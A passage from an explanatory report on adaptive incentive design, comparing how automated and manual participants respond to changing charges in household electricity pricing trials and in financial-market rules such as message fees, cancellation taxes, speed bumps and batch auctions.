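In one version of the method, the planner treats every response as a Nash equilibrium, which leads to large errors with slow learners. In the example, people have cut their consumption by 2.7 units after a week. A planner who took this as their final response would set a charge of 14.7 to bring them to 60, but at that charge they would eventually stop consuming altogether. The pooled figures led to a charge of only 1.89, so tracking the two groups separately can make the mistake worse.

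In the other version, the planner knows the form of the participants' learning rule and estimates its parameters. Separate data then become valuable. If the charge stays at 1, people cut 2.72 units in the first week and 2.53 in the second, which is 93.2% as much. If that ratio holds, the cuts will add up to 2.72/(1 − 0.932) = 40, which is correct. The same calculation on the pooled figures gives only 22.7, because the average cut doesn't shrink at a constant rate.

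Even with separate data, an estimate from two weeks isn't very reliable. If the designer measured the second cut as 2.40 instead of 2.53, the estimate would fall from 40 to 23. Real households also have holidays and cold spells, so a designer would probably need months of data, or a comparison group that doesn't face the charge.

Later methods also estimate and steer in a single loop. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that the planner's average shortfall relative to a planner who knew the types all along shrinks to zero. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* extends the approach to cases where current actions change future conditions, as when pollution builds up.

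### How long to wait

If a fraction λ of the gap remains after each period, as in the example, shrinking it to a fraction ε of its original size takes log(1/ε)/log(1/λ) periods. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) applies this model to SFpark, San Francisco's trial of demand-based parking prices. About every eight weeks, the city raised a block's hourly price by 25 cents if the block was more than 80% full, left it alone between 60% and 80%, and lowered it by 25 or 50 cents below 60%.

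Ray and colleagues estimated a weekly λ of 0.959 for one block of Beach Street, and that a price rise of one dollar would eventually lower occupancy there by about 16 percentage points. With that λ, drivers make only 28% of their adjustment in the first eight weeks and take 55 weeks to make 90% of it. By these figures, a block that starts 85% full would get three price rises when two would have been enough, and its occupancy would eventually fall to about 73%, which is still within the city's target range. Small price changes and a wide target range can therefore make up for measuring the response too early.

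Waiting for the full response isn't always best either. When Ray and colleagues simulated pricing for this block, holding each price for eight weeks led to the best price. Performance generally worsened with longer holds, which leave fewer chances to correct the price. A designer who saw only the results and had no model of how drivers respond did better with more frequent changes, because each trial was noisy. The best interval also differed between blocks. The study used real parking data but simulated how drivers responded to the new prices.

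Zrnic and colleagues also prove that a designer can use a fixed wait between changes, without lengthening it to get more complete responses. The result holds if participants improve steadily by gradient descent, the wait exceeds a minimum that depends on their speed, and participants continue from where they left off after each change. If they restarted from an arbitrary point each time, the errors would keep accumulating.

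A designer could also announce a schedule, such as a charge of 1 with the first review after eight months. This would stop the designer from reacting to the first week's figures and let people plan around a known charge. In *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), an earlier version of their work, Maheshwari and colleagues warn that frequent changes may destabilise a system and discourage people from taking part, though they don't test this. If the announcement doubled people's learning speed to 2% a day, which is a guess, they would close 90% of the gap in 114 days instead of 229.

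### What waiting costs

Waiting to change the charge is expensive if automated users are already doing harm. Suppose each unit does a constant harm of 1, but the designer doesn't know this and starts with a charge of 0.5. Automated users settle at 80 units within days. A charge that is wrong by δ costs society 20δ² a day for each user who has fully adjusted to it. Here δ is 0.5, so the loss is 5 a day. Waiting 229 days instead of 7 therefore costs about 1,110 more per automated user.

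But correcting the charge too soon can increase the loss. After a week, the charge calculated from the pooled figures would again be 1.89, and adopting it would raise the loss per automated user to about 16 a day. Moving the charge only halfway, to about 1.2, would reduce the loss to 0.8 a day. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a partial early correction can be much better than either a full correction or a long wait. A designer who can measure the harm directly can charge for it without waiting to see how anyone responds.

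The designer has even less reason to wait with some harms. Suppose a platform pays users 5 for each new customer they refer, and bots start registering 10,000 fake customers a day. Paying the bots costs 350,000 over a week and about 11.5 million over 229 days. The platform may need months to learn whether the bonus brings in genuine customers, but the fake ones aren't worth paying for whatever it learns. It can stop those payments immediately and keep the bonus for real referrals unchanged while people get used to it.

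## What happens when automated and manual users face the same changing price?

In the worked example, people eventually made the same adjustment as automated users, but took 229 days instead of four. Trials of household electricity prices suggest that when a price keeps changing, people responding by hand may never catch up. In these trials, some households adjust their electricity use themselves, while others have a thermostat or car charger that does it for them. These devices react quickly but don't learn strategically. They mostly follow rules set by the owner, the manufacturer or the utility, such as letting the house get two degrees warmer when electricity is expensive.

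### What each kind of price asks of a household

A time-of-use price follows a fixed timetable. In Ontario in the summer of 2019, for example, weekday electricity cost the most from 11 am to 5 pm and the least from 7 pm to 7 am. A household can adapt to this with one decision, such as always running the dishwasher after 7 pm.

A real-time price usually changes every hour with the wholesale market, so a household has to keep checking it and deciding how much electricity to use. Real-time prices therefore test reaction speed as well as learning speed, while time-of-use prices mainly test learning speed. Variable peak pricing is a compromise in which the peak hours are fixed but the utility announces their price the day before.

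### Following a price that changes daily

In *Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing*, Bollinger and Hartmann (2018) studied 2,210 households in the southern United States in the summer of 2011. A utility randomly assigned them a web portal showing prices and usage, an in-home display, a thermostat that could switch off the air conditioning when the price rose, or all three. It also assigned them one of two price plans. On the time-of-use plan, a kilowatt-hour cost 4.2 cents off-peak and 23 cents from 2 pm to 7 pm on weekdays. On the variable plan, the price in those hours ranged from 4.5 to 46 cents. Both plans allowed a "critical" price of 46 cents with two hours' notice. A control group paid about 8.4 cents at all times.

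During critical hours, the control group used 3.68 kilowatts on average. The other groups used less:

| Equipment | Reduction on time-of-use plan (kW) | Reduction on variable plan (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Web portal | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Home display | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Thermostat | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| All three | 0.99 | 1.17 |

A household may have used less in expensive hours without responding to that day's price, for example because someone turned the air conditioning down in June and forgot about it. Comparing expensive days with cheap ones doesn't isolate the effect of price, because prices are high when it is hot and everybody uses more. Bollinger and Hartmann used the control group's consumption to account for conditions such as the weather, and checked whether the other households used less when their own price was higher. A 10% higher price reduced usage by about 0.4% in households with a portal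 or a display, and by 2% to 2.5% in those with a thermostat. They concluded that only automation produced the short-term response needed to justify real-time pricing.

That may be too strong as a general rule. In *Knowledge is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2013) found that households with frequent information about their electricity usage responded much more to temporary price rises than households without it, and their survey suggested that learning was the reason. The informed households also saved electricity outside the high-price periods, so part of what they learned was a general habit of using less.

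Thermostats can have large effects in other trials too. Harding and Lamarche (2016) report in *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology* that households with smart thermostats on time-of-use prices cut their peak consumption by up to 48% and moved a substantial amount of it to off-peak hours. The 48% is the largest reduction they found, so it isn't comparable with the averages from other trials.

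### A thermostat feature that most people didn't switch on

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested automation in 2,133 Ontario households that already owned Ecobee thermostats. In August 2019, Ecobee encouraged 1,319 of them, chosen at random, to activate a feature that cools the house before the price rises and then lets it get 1 to 4°F warmer than the owner's usual setting. Owners control the size of these adjustments with a slider.

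Among households that activated the feature because of the encouragement, air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes per peak hour, a cut of 88%. The average cut across all the households Ecobee encouraged was 1.7 minutes, because only 367 of the 1,319 had the feature running. The average again describes neither the households that used the feature nor those that didn't very well.

Households lost little comfort. Blonz and colleagues measured the difference between the indoor temperature and the household's preferred one, counting only hours when a sensor detected somebody at home. In peak hours, this difference grew by about 0.2°F on average. Households across the sample manually overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, and in those hours they roughly cancelled the feature's effect. Only 7% of enrolled households later turned the feature off.

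### Attention, effort or unwillingness?

People who don't respond to a price may not have noticed it, may not think responding is worth the trouble, or may not want to use less. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating these explanations. The researchers ran a 17-month trial with a Canadian utility that paid households to use less electricity during three-hour "peak events", three or four times a month. A household could earn C$1 for a 10% cut and up to C$3 for a 50% cut. The events were timed randomly and separately for each household, and the utility notified households 21 hours and two hours ahead.

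One group of 177 households had equipment that let the utility turn down their heating, water heaters or car chargers automatically, and they could press a button to opt out. Another 184 had the same equipment but had to press a button to take part. A third group of 242 had no such equipment. The automated group cut its consumption by 26.3% during events, compared with 4.8% for the group that had to opt in and 5.3% for the group without the equipment.

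The manual households didn't catch up, as each group's response stayed fairly steady in size throughout the trial. Bollinger and Hartmann found no change over their summer either. There was therefore no sign that the manual households were missing out only temporarily.

The equipment can't explain the difference, because the first two groups had the same controllers. Unwillingness to use less probably doesn't explain much of it either, because households in the automated group opted out only 4% of the time, measured per device and event. That low rate could partly reflect inattention, since people who ignore the app won't opt in or out. But people do step in when they are uncomfortable. In the Ecobee data, more than three-quarters of households overrode their thermostats at least once, typically after the temperature had moved away from the one they preferred.

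The app records help to separate attention from effort. On event days, households in the two manual groups cut their consumption by 2% when they didn't open the app and by about 6% when they did. In the automated group, the figures were 22% and 25%. Noticing the event therefore seems to account for roughly 4 of the 20 percentage points between the groups, and perhaps fewer, because people may open the app on days when they already plan to save. Most of the difference remained even when people opened the app, which suggests that the main obstacle is the effort of acting each time for a dollar or two.

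Doubling the top reward to C$6 made no detectable difference. Money may not matter much to households, or the increase may have been too small, since a household that cut its usage by 30% earned only C$1 more. A much larger reward might have worked, although the rewards were already in the range of North American caps on wholesale prices.

People seem to do better when one decision is enough, as we would expect if repeated effort is the obstacle. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, offered one group of electric-car owners in Alberta 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during fixed off-peak hours. Most electric cars let the owner schedule charging in an app. The group's off-peak charging rose by 54% without anyone else controlling the chargers. Bernard, Hackett and colleagues (2024), in *Decarbonizing Heat*, found that a British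 time-of-use tariff for heat pumps halved consumption during the evening peak. Canary Media describes research by economist Koichiro Ito's team in which people came to ignore text messages asking them to save electricity, while those who paid more at peak times formed lasting habits.

However, even a single decision can put people off. To use the Ecobee feature, owners had to enter their electricity supplier and price plan, and many dropped out at those steps. *Improving uptake of time-of-use tariffs* (Users TCP, 2026) describes a trial with British Gas in which the most effective email persuaded 2.4% of recipients to sign up for such a tariff. Another Users TCP report covers an automated thermostat programme in Ontario, where marketing raised enrolment from about 0.03% to between 0.05% and 0.08%. Some customers weren't eligible, and the programme was already in its second year, but a designer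 still shouldn't expect automation to spread just because it saves people effort.

People who do enrol in automated control seem fairly comfortable with it. In early 2025, the British charity Nesta adjusted the heat-pump schedules of 58 homes every weekday for about three months. Nesta reports that participants were willing to continue, though some expected extra payment. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Willingness to Accept Discomfort* (Brown, Myers and Shaffer, 2026) registers a larger test of what makes people opt out, but it has no results yet.

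### Who pays when some households can't respond?

The trials provide little evidence about households that lose money, because their designers protected participants in ways that a real tariff might not. The utility in Bollinger and Hartmann's trial guaranteed that nobody would pay more than on their old plan, and the peak events in Canada offered only rewards.

Bollinger and Hartmann's estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a 1% higher peak price reduces peak consumption by 0.25% in automated households and 0.04% in manual ones, and that the utility wants to cut total peak consumption by 10%. If every household were automated, the utility would need to raise the peak price by 52%. If it sets that price after a trial with only automated households, but half of its customers are manual, total peak consumption falls by just 5.8%. Manual households pay 50% more for their peak electricity,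 and automated ones pay 37% more.

To reach its target, the utility would have to raise the peak price to 2.1 times the original. Manual households would then pay about 105% more for peak electricity, and automated ones 75% more. Cheaper off-peak electricity would offset part of the increase for both groups. In this calculation, manual households also benefit when their neighbours automate, provided the utility lowers the peak price as households' overall response to it grows.

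Households that can't respond to price changes also lose out when electricity is cheap, because they use less than they would like. Bollinger and Hartmann estimate that adding a thermostat to a home display is worth just under $30 a summer to a household, while the device costs about $250. The utility gains more than $800 per device from postponing investment in new capacity. It therefore had good reason to pay for the thermostats itself, and later gave them to all households in its area.

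The unresponsive households may not be the poorest. In the peak-event trial, households earning over C$150,000 cut their consumption by about 10 percentage points less than those earning under C$50,000, after allowing for their equipment and programme. But the trial included only homeowners with suitable devices and left out flats. Tenants may be unresponsive because they can't install a controller, while wealthy homeowners may be unresponsive because they don't want to make the effort.

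Automated households don't share the burden equally either. In the Ecobee trial, they all saved about C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, but only people who were usually home in the daytime became noticeably less comfortable. Their homes were about half a degree Fahrenheit further from the temperature they preferred.

### When every device answers the same signal

A price that works well for one device can cause trouble when many devices respond to it at once. Suppose ten electric cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. Together they draw 70 kilowatts if they all start when the cheap period begins at 10 pm, but they need no more than 28 kilowatts at any time if they take turns until 6 am.

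This matters most for the local transformer, which often serves fewer than a dozen homes. The capacity it needs is roughly:

q_T = Σ (q̄_i + λ K_i σ_i)

Here q̄_i is household i's average peak demand, σ_i is how much that demand varies, and λ is a safety margin. K_i measures how closely the household's swings in demand coincide with its neighbours'. A shared cheap period can raise K_i, and so the capacity needed, even if nobody uses more electricity in total.

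The electric-car trial tested this with 202 cars. Seventy had the off-peak reward, 62 were in a control group, and 70 were in a "managed" group, whose owners let software decide when to charge as long as the car was ready on time. Few homes in the area had electric cars, so the researchers put the cars into imaginary groups of ten and calculated when each group would have overloaded a shared transformer.

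Bailey and colleagues found that the off-peak reward reduced overloads in peak hours by 70% but increased them in off-peak hours by 133%. Managed charging reduced peak overloads by 66% without increasing off-peak ones. Because the two periods were equally long, these estimates imply that total overload rose by about 10% with the reward and nearly halved with managed charging. Compared with the control group, average maximum demand was 24% higher with the reward and 17% lower with managed charging. If a utility has to install larger transformers to handle the higher peak under the reward and spreads the cost over all its customers, households without a car or a smart device will pay part of that cost.

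Real-time prices would probably make the problem worse, as Bailey and colleagues point out, because they concentrate the cheapest electricity in fewer hours. A wholesale price also doesn't reflect whether one street's transformer is overloaded.

Heating and cooling can produce smaller versions of the same effect. In the peak-event trial, the automated group's consumption jumped after each event as water heaters and heating came back on. Ecobee's feature caused a short spike at 6 am, when air conditioners cooled houses ahead of the 7 am price rise. None of this requires devices to learn or coordinate deliberately; they only need to follow similar rules and the same timetable. (AI agents can also crowd onto one road after receiving the same message.)

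The usual remedy is to spread out the start times. Bollinger and Hartmann recommend this for thermostats, and Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), a consultancy report, finds that active management reduces the jump in charging that time-of-use prices cause. In the Alberta trial, car owners overrode the software in only 44 of 5,743 managed charging sessions. However, 20 of the 70 managed cars left the trial early, compared with 9 in the reward group and 3 in the control group. Nine of those 20 left after a software problem forced a password reset and their owners never reconnected them.

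## Do rules aimed at fast traders help or hurt slow ones?

The households in the electricity trials bought from a utility and affected each other only indirectly. In a stock market, fast and slow traders trade with each other, so a rule that changes what fast traders do also changes the prices slow traders get. Regulators and exchanges have tried charging fast traders for their messages and delaying their orders. In most of the evidence on these rules, the fast traders are firms whose programs follow prepared instructions. The slow traders range from individuals with brokerage accounts to pension funds.

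### How speed can help and hurt

A limit order offers to buy or sell at a stated price and stays on the exchange until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order accepts the best offer waiting. If the best offers are to buy at $9.99 and to sell at $10.01, the bid-ask spread is the 2-cent difference. Someone who buys and immediately sells with market orders loses 2 cents a share to whoever posted the limit orders. Market makers are firms that post offers on both sides to earn the spread.

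Waiting offers are risky for the traders who post them. If news makes the share worth 10.06, an offer to sell at 10.01 becomes a "stale quote", and the first trader to accept it makes 5 cents at the seller's expense. Economists call this adverse selection, which means trading against someone better informed. Market makers widen their spreads to cover the losses.

Suppose a market maker buys at h cents below a share's value and sells at h cents above it. It earns h on each of n ordinary trades. In another m trades, the value has just moved by J cents and a faster trader picks off the quote, so the market maker loses J − h. It breaks even when

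n × h = m × (J − h), or h = J × m/(n + m)

If J is 5 cents and there are 10 stale trades for every 90 ordinary ones, the market maker needs an h of 0.5 cents. If the market maker gets faster and cancels half of its stale quotes in time, h falls to 0.26 cents. If the traders hunting for stale quotes get faster instead and catch twice as many, h rises to 0.91 cents. So speed can roughly halve or nearly double what ordinary traders pay, depending on whether the market maker or the traders hunting for stale quotes get faster.

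Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) cite evidence in their review *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* that fast traders can either narrow or widen spreads. Fast firms that post quotes typically narrow them. But spreads also narrow when bad weather disrupts the microwave link between Chicago and New York, which only a few traders can use.

*Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) summarises the findings of Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill on speed races in the London market. The same six firms accounted for 82% of the winning orders and 87% of the losing ones. Slow traders rarely take part in these races, but they help to pay for them through wider spreads.

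### A fee on every message

In April 2012, the Canadian regulator IIROC began charging for every order, change and cancellation as well as for trades, to recover the cost of supervising the market. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compared March with April for 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, and spreads rose by 9%.

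The fee was tiny, at about 0.022 cents per message. The heaviest users, 94 of the 3,516 trader identities, each averaged 250,000 messages and about 5,000 trades a day. The message fee cost each of them around $55 a day, or 1.1 cents per trade. The exchange paid a rebate of over 60 cents when a typical limit order of 200 shares traded. The regulator's charge per trade also rose, from an estimated 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents.

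Malinova and colleagues think that firms reacted so strongly because they didn't know what the fee would be. IIROC calculated it after the month ended by dividing its costs among all messages, so each firm's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent. If a few heavy users had withdrawn, the rest could have faced a very large bill. A designer who treated the 30% fall as the response to a known fee of 0.022 cents would probably greatly overestimate the effect of the next small fee.

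The heavy users mostly posted quotes. They made 74% of their trades by volume with limit orders and were on the posting side of about 48% of all transactions. The fee made it more expensive to keep those quotes up to date, though it didn't slow the traders' computers. The trading firm Getco had warned IIROC that market makers would update their quotes less often and widen their spreads to cover the extra risk.

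The cost of a market order can be split into two parts:

effective spread = price impact + realised spread

The effective spread is the distance between the trade price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling offers. Price impact is how far that midpoint moves against the trader who posted the quote over the next five minutes, and the realised spread is what that trader keeps after price impact. Between March and April, the average effective spread rose from 6.2 to 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), but price impact rose from 8.5 to 9.6, so the realised spread fell from −2.3 to −2.9. Market orders became more expensive, yet traders who posted quotes lost more before rebates.

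### Who paid the fee?

Malinova and colleagues calculated how much individual investors and institutions (here defined as traders who build very large positions) made per dollar traded, using the day's closing price to value what they still held.

| Trader and order type | March (basis points) | April (basis points) | Estimated effect of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, market orders | −3.2 | −4.3 | No clear change |
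| Individuals, limit orders | −1.6 | −5.2 | Lower |
| Institutions, market orders | 3.2 | 7.2 | Higher |
| Institutions, limit orders | −0.4 | −1.2 | No clear change |

Individuals in this sample made about 46% of their trades by volume with limit orders, although people often assume they trade almost entirely with market orders. Their losses came from these limit orders. Malinova and colleagues had predicted that slow traders' limit orders would be unaffected, because slow traders were never quick enough to cancel them, so the results leave the cause of the losses unclear.

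In the 2013 draft, individuals didn't pay significantly wider spreads on their market orders, and a 2015 abstract repeats this. The paper later became *Taxing high frequency market making: Who pays the bill* (2016). Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, report that the 2018 version finds a significant increase of 0.9 basis points in individuals' effective spreads. Institutional orders carried out entirely with market orders cost 4.9 basis points more than before. For those that also used limit orders, the increase was 1.2 basis points and wasn't statistically significant. On the later estimates, a fee paid mainly by fast firms made trading more expensive for individuals too.

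Some slow traders gained. Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million large institutional orders on Canadian exchanges. Institutions usually carry out such orders in many small pieces. The study split the cost of an order into a part that doesn't depend on its size and the price impact, meaning how far the order itself pushes the price. After the fee, the first part rose by about 3 basis points and the price impact fell by about 15%, so orders below roughly $2 million became more expensive and larger ones became cheaper.

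If price impact is proportional to size, a $2 million order must have had an impact of about 20 basis points before the fee, because 15% of 20 is 3. On the same assumption, a $500,000 order would cost about $110 more after the fee, and a $10 million order would cost about $12,000 less. Both estimates are probably too large, because impact usually grows more slowly than size.

Fast market makers raise the cost of large orders partly by competing with the institutions that place them. After selling to an institution that is still buying, they buy shares to replace what they sold. Korajczyk and Murphy found that fast market makers unwound 32.4% of a typical position every 15 minutes while a large order was under way, compared with 21.6% at other times. They seem to detect such orders from public information, such as recent price changes and an imbalance between buying and selling. The first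 section described the AFM's worry that adaptive algorithms might learn to do this.

The fee most helped the institutions with the best trading records, whose price impact fell by 28%. Other institutions saw little change, so it is hard to say whether the fee helped "slow traders" as a group. The same person may have lost on orders placed from a phone and gained through a pension fund.

The effect of a similar fee might also depend on how volatile the market is. Korajczyk and Murphy cite a model in which such a fee narrows spreads in calm markets and widens them in volatile ones.

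### Charges on cancellations, trades and winnings

France taxes changed and cancelled orders by value. According to the Tax Policy Center, a US research group, the tax applies to traders whose programs send, change or cancel orders within half a second. A trader who changes or cancels more than 80% of the orders they send in a day pays 0.01% of the value of the orders above that threshold. Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013.

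For some firms, the French tax would be much heavier than the Canadian fee. Suppose a firm sends 100 orders of €5,000 each and cancels 97 of them, roughly the share of limit orders that went unfilled for the heavy Canadian users. The first 80 cancellations are untaxed, so the firm owes tax on 17 orders. That comes to €8.50, or €2.83 for each of the three orders that trade, compared with about 1 cent per trade for the Canadian message fee.

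Exchanges can set a similar threshold through an order-to-trade fee, which a firm pays when its orders exceed a fixed multiple of its trades. The firm can avoid the fee by cancelling less or trading more. A market maker that cancels less will probably widen its spread, as in Canada. One that trades more may start accepting other traders' quotes, which could be worse for slow traders than the cancellations were.

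A financial transaction tax applies to each completed trade, so a firm that makes thousands of trades a day is taxed far more often than someone who buys a share and keeps it for ten years. But in the break-even formula above, a tax of t cents per trade on the market maker raises h by t. If competition keeps market makers at break-even and the mix of trades stays the same, people who send market orders pay the whole tax.

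A designer could instead tax the most successful traders. In June 2011, the betting exchange Betfair began taking up to 60% of the future profits of its most profitable 0.1% of traders. Alasdair Brown (2014) writes that this appears to have driven some of them away, so that the market lost their information. The remaining customers faced fewer well-informed opponents, but the odds may have predicted results less accurately.

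### What a delay does to a race

A speed bump is a deliberate delay between an order's arrival at an exchange and its processing. A symmetric speed bump delays all orders and cancellations equally. An asymmetric one usually delays orders that would accept a waiting quote but lets the quote's owner cancel immediately.

Suppose three traders race to take a stale quote while its owner tries to cancel it. If their messages arrive at random, at average rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ for the traders and λₘ for the owner, trader 1 wins with probability

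λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λₘ)

Adding the same delay to every message doesn't change the order of arrival, so each trader's chance of winning stays the same. If only the traders wait an extra d seconds, the quote also has to remain in place for that long, which multiplies each trader's chance by e^(−λₘd). If everybody takes 5 seconds on average, each trader wins 25% of the time without a delay and 17% with an asymmetric delay of 2 seconds. The asymmetric delay makes the race worth less to the traders, but each still gains by being faster than the other two.

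Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested this question with 56 management students in Toronto. In each of 32 rounds, groups of three raced for a prize of 100 coins against a computer that tried to cancel the prize. Before each race, the students could spend some or all of a budget on speed. For those with the cheapest technology, spending the whole budget cut the average arrival time from 5 seconds to half a second.

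Without a delay, they spent 75% of their budgets on speed. Asymmetric delays reduced this spending by 20%, and symmetric ones made hardly any difference. Adding 2 seconds to an asymmetric delay cut spending by a further 8%. Khapko and Zoican had expected random delays to encourage spending, because a fast trader might get ahead of a rival who drew a longer delay, but they found no clear difference in spending between random and fixed delays.

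### Two studies of one exchange

On 21 September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha started delaying most incoming orders by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and posting limit orders above a minimum size, usually at least 500 shares. They could also cancel these orders without delay.

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that Alpha's delay on orders mainly helped fast market makers. An institution that wants more shares than any one exchange offers uses software to send orders to several at once. With the delay in place, fast firms could see the institution's trades on other exchanges and cancel their quotes on Alpha before its order got through. They had reason to cancel because, according to the paper's 2016 draft, trades spread across several exchanges made up 53% of volume and lost money for those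 who had posted the quotes, while trades on a single exchange were profitable for them.

Before the delay, about 15% of the shares on offer at Alpha were withdrawn without trading once market orders began to arrive at any venue. After the delay began, that rose to about two-thirds. Institutional trading on Alpha halved, and its market makers kept over a cent more from the spread. Market makers elsewhere received more of the orders that lose them money, and Chen and colleagues estimate that spreads across the market widened by about 0.2 cents.

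Slow market makers can't cancel their quotes within a 3-millisecond delay, although exchanges often promote asymmetric delays as protection for them. Chen and colleagues compared Alpha, which had such a delay, with CX2, which had similar fees and no delay. Fast market makers earned more on Alpha than on CX2, and slower ones earned less.

*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a study by staff of the Bank of Canada and IIROC, reached a different conclusion about the wider market. It examined 240 stocks and found no material change in market-wide trading costs, compared with either earlier levels or similar US stocks. Effective spreads improved slightly. The average trade on Alpha grew from 150 to 260 shares, probably because of the minimum order size.

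Part of the disagreement is about which orders went to Alpha. Chen and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of trades. Anderson and colleagues could see which trading desk had sent each order, so they could identify individual investors more reliably. They found that Alpha competed for individuals' orders with exchanges that already attracted those orders by paying for market orders. The main exchanges' share of individuals' orders rose, which weakens the claim that Alpha left other market makers with a worse mix of customers.

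It doesn't explain why the two teams measured different changes in the spread, because anyone can calculate the spread without knowing who traded. The choice of stocks, dates and comparisons probably matters more. Anderson and colleagues left out about four weeks around the change. They also report averages across all their stocks, which could easily hide a small increase in some of them. Chen and colleagues found wider spreads only in stocks where a single trade often uses up the best offer.

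Alpha also changed its fees and introduced the minimum order size on the same day, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate. The comparison with CX2 accounts for the fees but not the order size. Alpha is therefore reasonable evidence that a delay can help fast market makers avoid large orders, but much weaker evidence about what that costs everyone else.

### Who can act before the delay ends?

The US exchange IEX protects slow traders in another way. It delays all incoming messages by 350 millionths of a second, but immediately updates "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the market automatically. The owner of a pegged order doesn't need fast equipment, because the exchange updates the price. Aramian and Comerton-Forde classify the delay as asymmetric because these updates skip it, although many people call it symmetric.

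In *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition*, Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2018) found slower reactions, less trading based on traces of other people's orders, and better market quality after the IEX exchange introduced its delay. IEX had about 2% of the market when Aramian and Comerton-Forde wrote their review, so the results may not apply to a large exchange.

In June 2019, Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, began delaying orders that accept a waiting quote. The delay was 3 milliseconds for French share options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a set price. Le Moign estimates that quoted spreads fell by 15.9%, but the effective spread, which is what traders actually paid, fell by only 0.6%. Trading volume fell by 5.1%.

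Conditions also improved on Euronext, a competing exchange without a delay. For options traded on both exchanges, spreads fell by 8.5% on Eurex and 7.2% on Euronext. Le Moign suggests competition between the two exchanges increased. But for options traded only on Eurex, signs of high-frequency trading decreased and nothing else clearly changed. If protection from stale quotes had caused the improvement, conditions for these options should have improved too, so something else may have helped both exchanges that year.

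In live sports betting, the fast party can be a spectator at the event who bets on what they see before people watching a delayed broadcast can react. Britain's Gambling Commission calls this "courtsiding". Betfair therefore delays bets placed during play. Bet Angel's *Why is there a delay when placing bets?* (2023), a software company's help page, puts the delay at up to 12 seconds, depending on the sport and market. It quotes Betfair's explanation that customers need time to cancel unmatched bets when conditions change.

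*Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* examines changes to these delays. Longer delays led to narrower spreads, more money on offer and more betting. This is the most encouraging result for slow participants, and the length of the delay probably helps explain it.

| Market | Delay | Who can update a quote in time |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | 0.35 milliseconds | The exchange, for pegged orders |
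| TSX Alpha | 1–3 milliseconds | Programs |
| Eurex | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Programs |
| Betfair | Up to 12 seconds | Programs and attentive people |

A stock exchange would find it hard to copy Betfair's delay. Investors who had to wait several seconds for every trade would risk the price moving in the meantime, and they could usually trade on another exchange instead.

### Trading in batches

In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, which would remove most of the value of tiny speed advantages. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then executes them together at the single price where supply meets demand, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage.

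On an ordinary exchange, a trader who is 5 millionths of a second faster than a rival wins every race to respond to news. If the exchange instead executes trades at 100-millisecond intervals, the faster trader benefits only when news breaks so late that the rival can't respond before the interval ends but the faster trader can. That happens for about one piece of news in 20,000.

Batch auctions could benefit even slow traders who never react to news. Suppose a person has offered to sell 100 shares at 10.00, and news raises each share's value to 10.05. On an ordinary exchange, the first program to arrive buys them at 10.00. In a batch auction, several programs have time to bid. If two of them each bid 10.05 for 100 shares, demand exceeds supply at any lower price, so the person sells at 10.05. This protection depends on competition between fast traders, so it would fail if only one of them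 noticed the news.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that effective spreads would be 17% lower in a hypothetical market without these races. Some European exchanges hold periodic auctions, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde note that these differ from the original proposal and have only a limited share of trading.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

Exchanges and regulators haven't settled on one approach. Eurex has gradually extended its delay, which has covered all the equity and index options it trades since February 2022. In the United States, the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed delaying only orders that accept waiting quotes, but the Securities and Exchange Commission didn't approve it. Greenwich, a consultancy, believes this was largely because the delay discriminated against some traders while US rules would have protected the exchange's quotes, obliging other traders to take account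 of them. Alpha's quotes had no such protection after its redesign.

In 2016 the London-based exchange Aquis introduced a stricter rule. It banned firms trading with their own money from accepting waiting quotes, in effect an endless delay for those firms. According to a study that Aramian and Comerton-Forde summarise, spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and adverse selection by 16%. Aquis lifted the ban in 2023, saying that trading interest had fallen and orders took longer to complete. Its chief executive said that clients had come to care more about trading quickly than about whom they traded with.

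Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, have recently adopted delays too. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that Crypto.com holds customers' sports bets for three seconds but exempts market makers, who are often professionals and can use those seconds to change their prices. As on Alpha, the delay directly protects the professionals' quotes, and customers gain only if the professionals offer better odds in return.

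Polymarket, another prediction market, made the rules for its own delay stricter in June 2026. According to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026), traders on its crypto and finance markets can no longer cancel an order during the 250 milliseconds it waits. Without this lock, a program could send an order, watch the price during the delay and cancel if the trade no longer looked good, so a delay meant to protect quotes would give fast traders an advantage.

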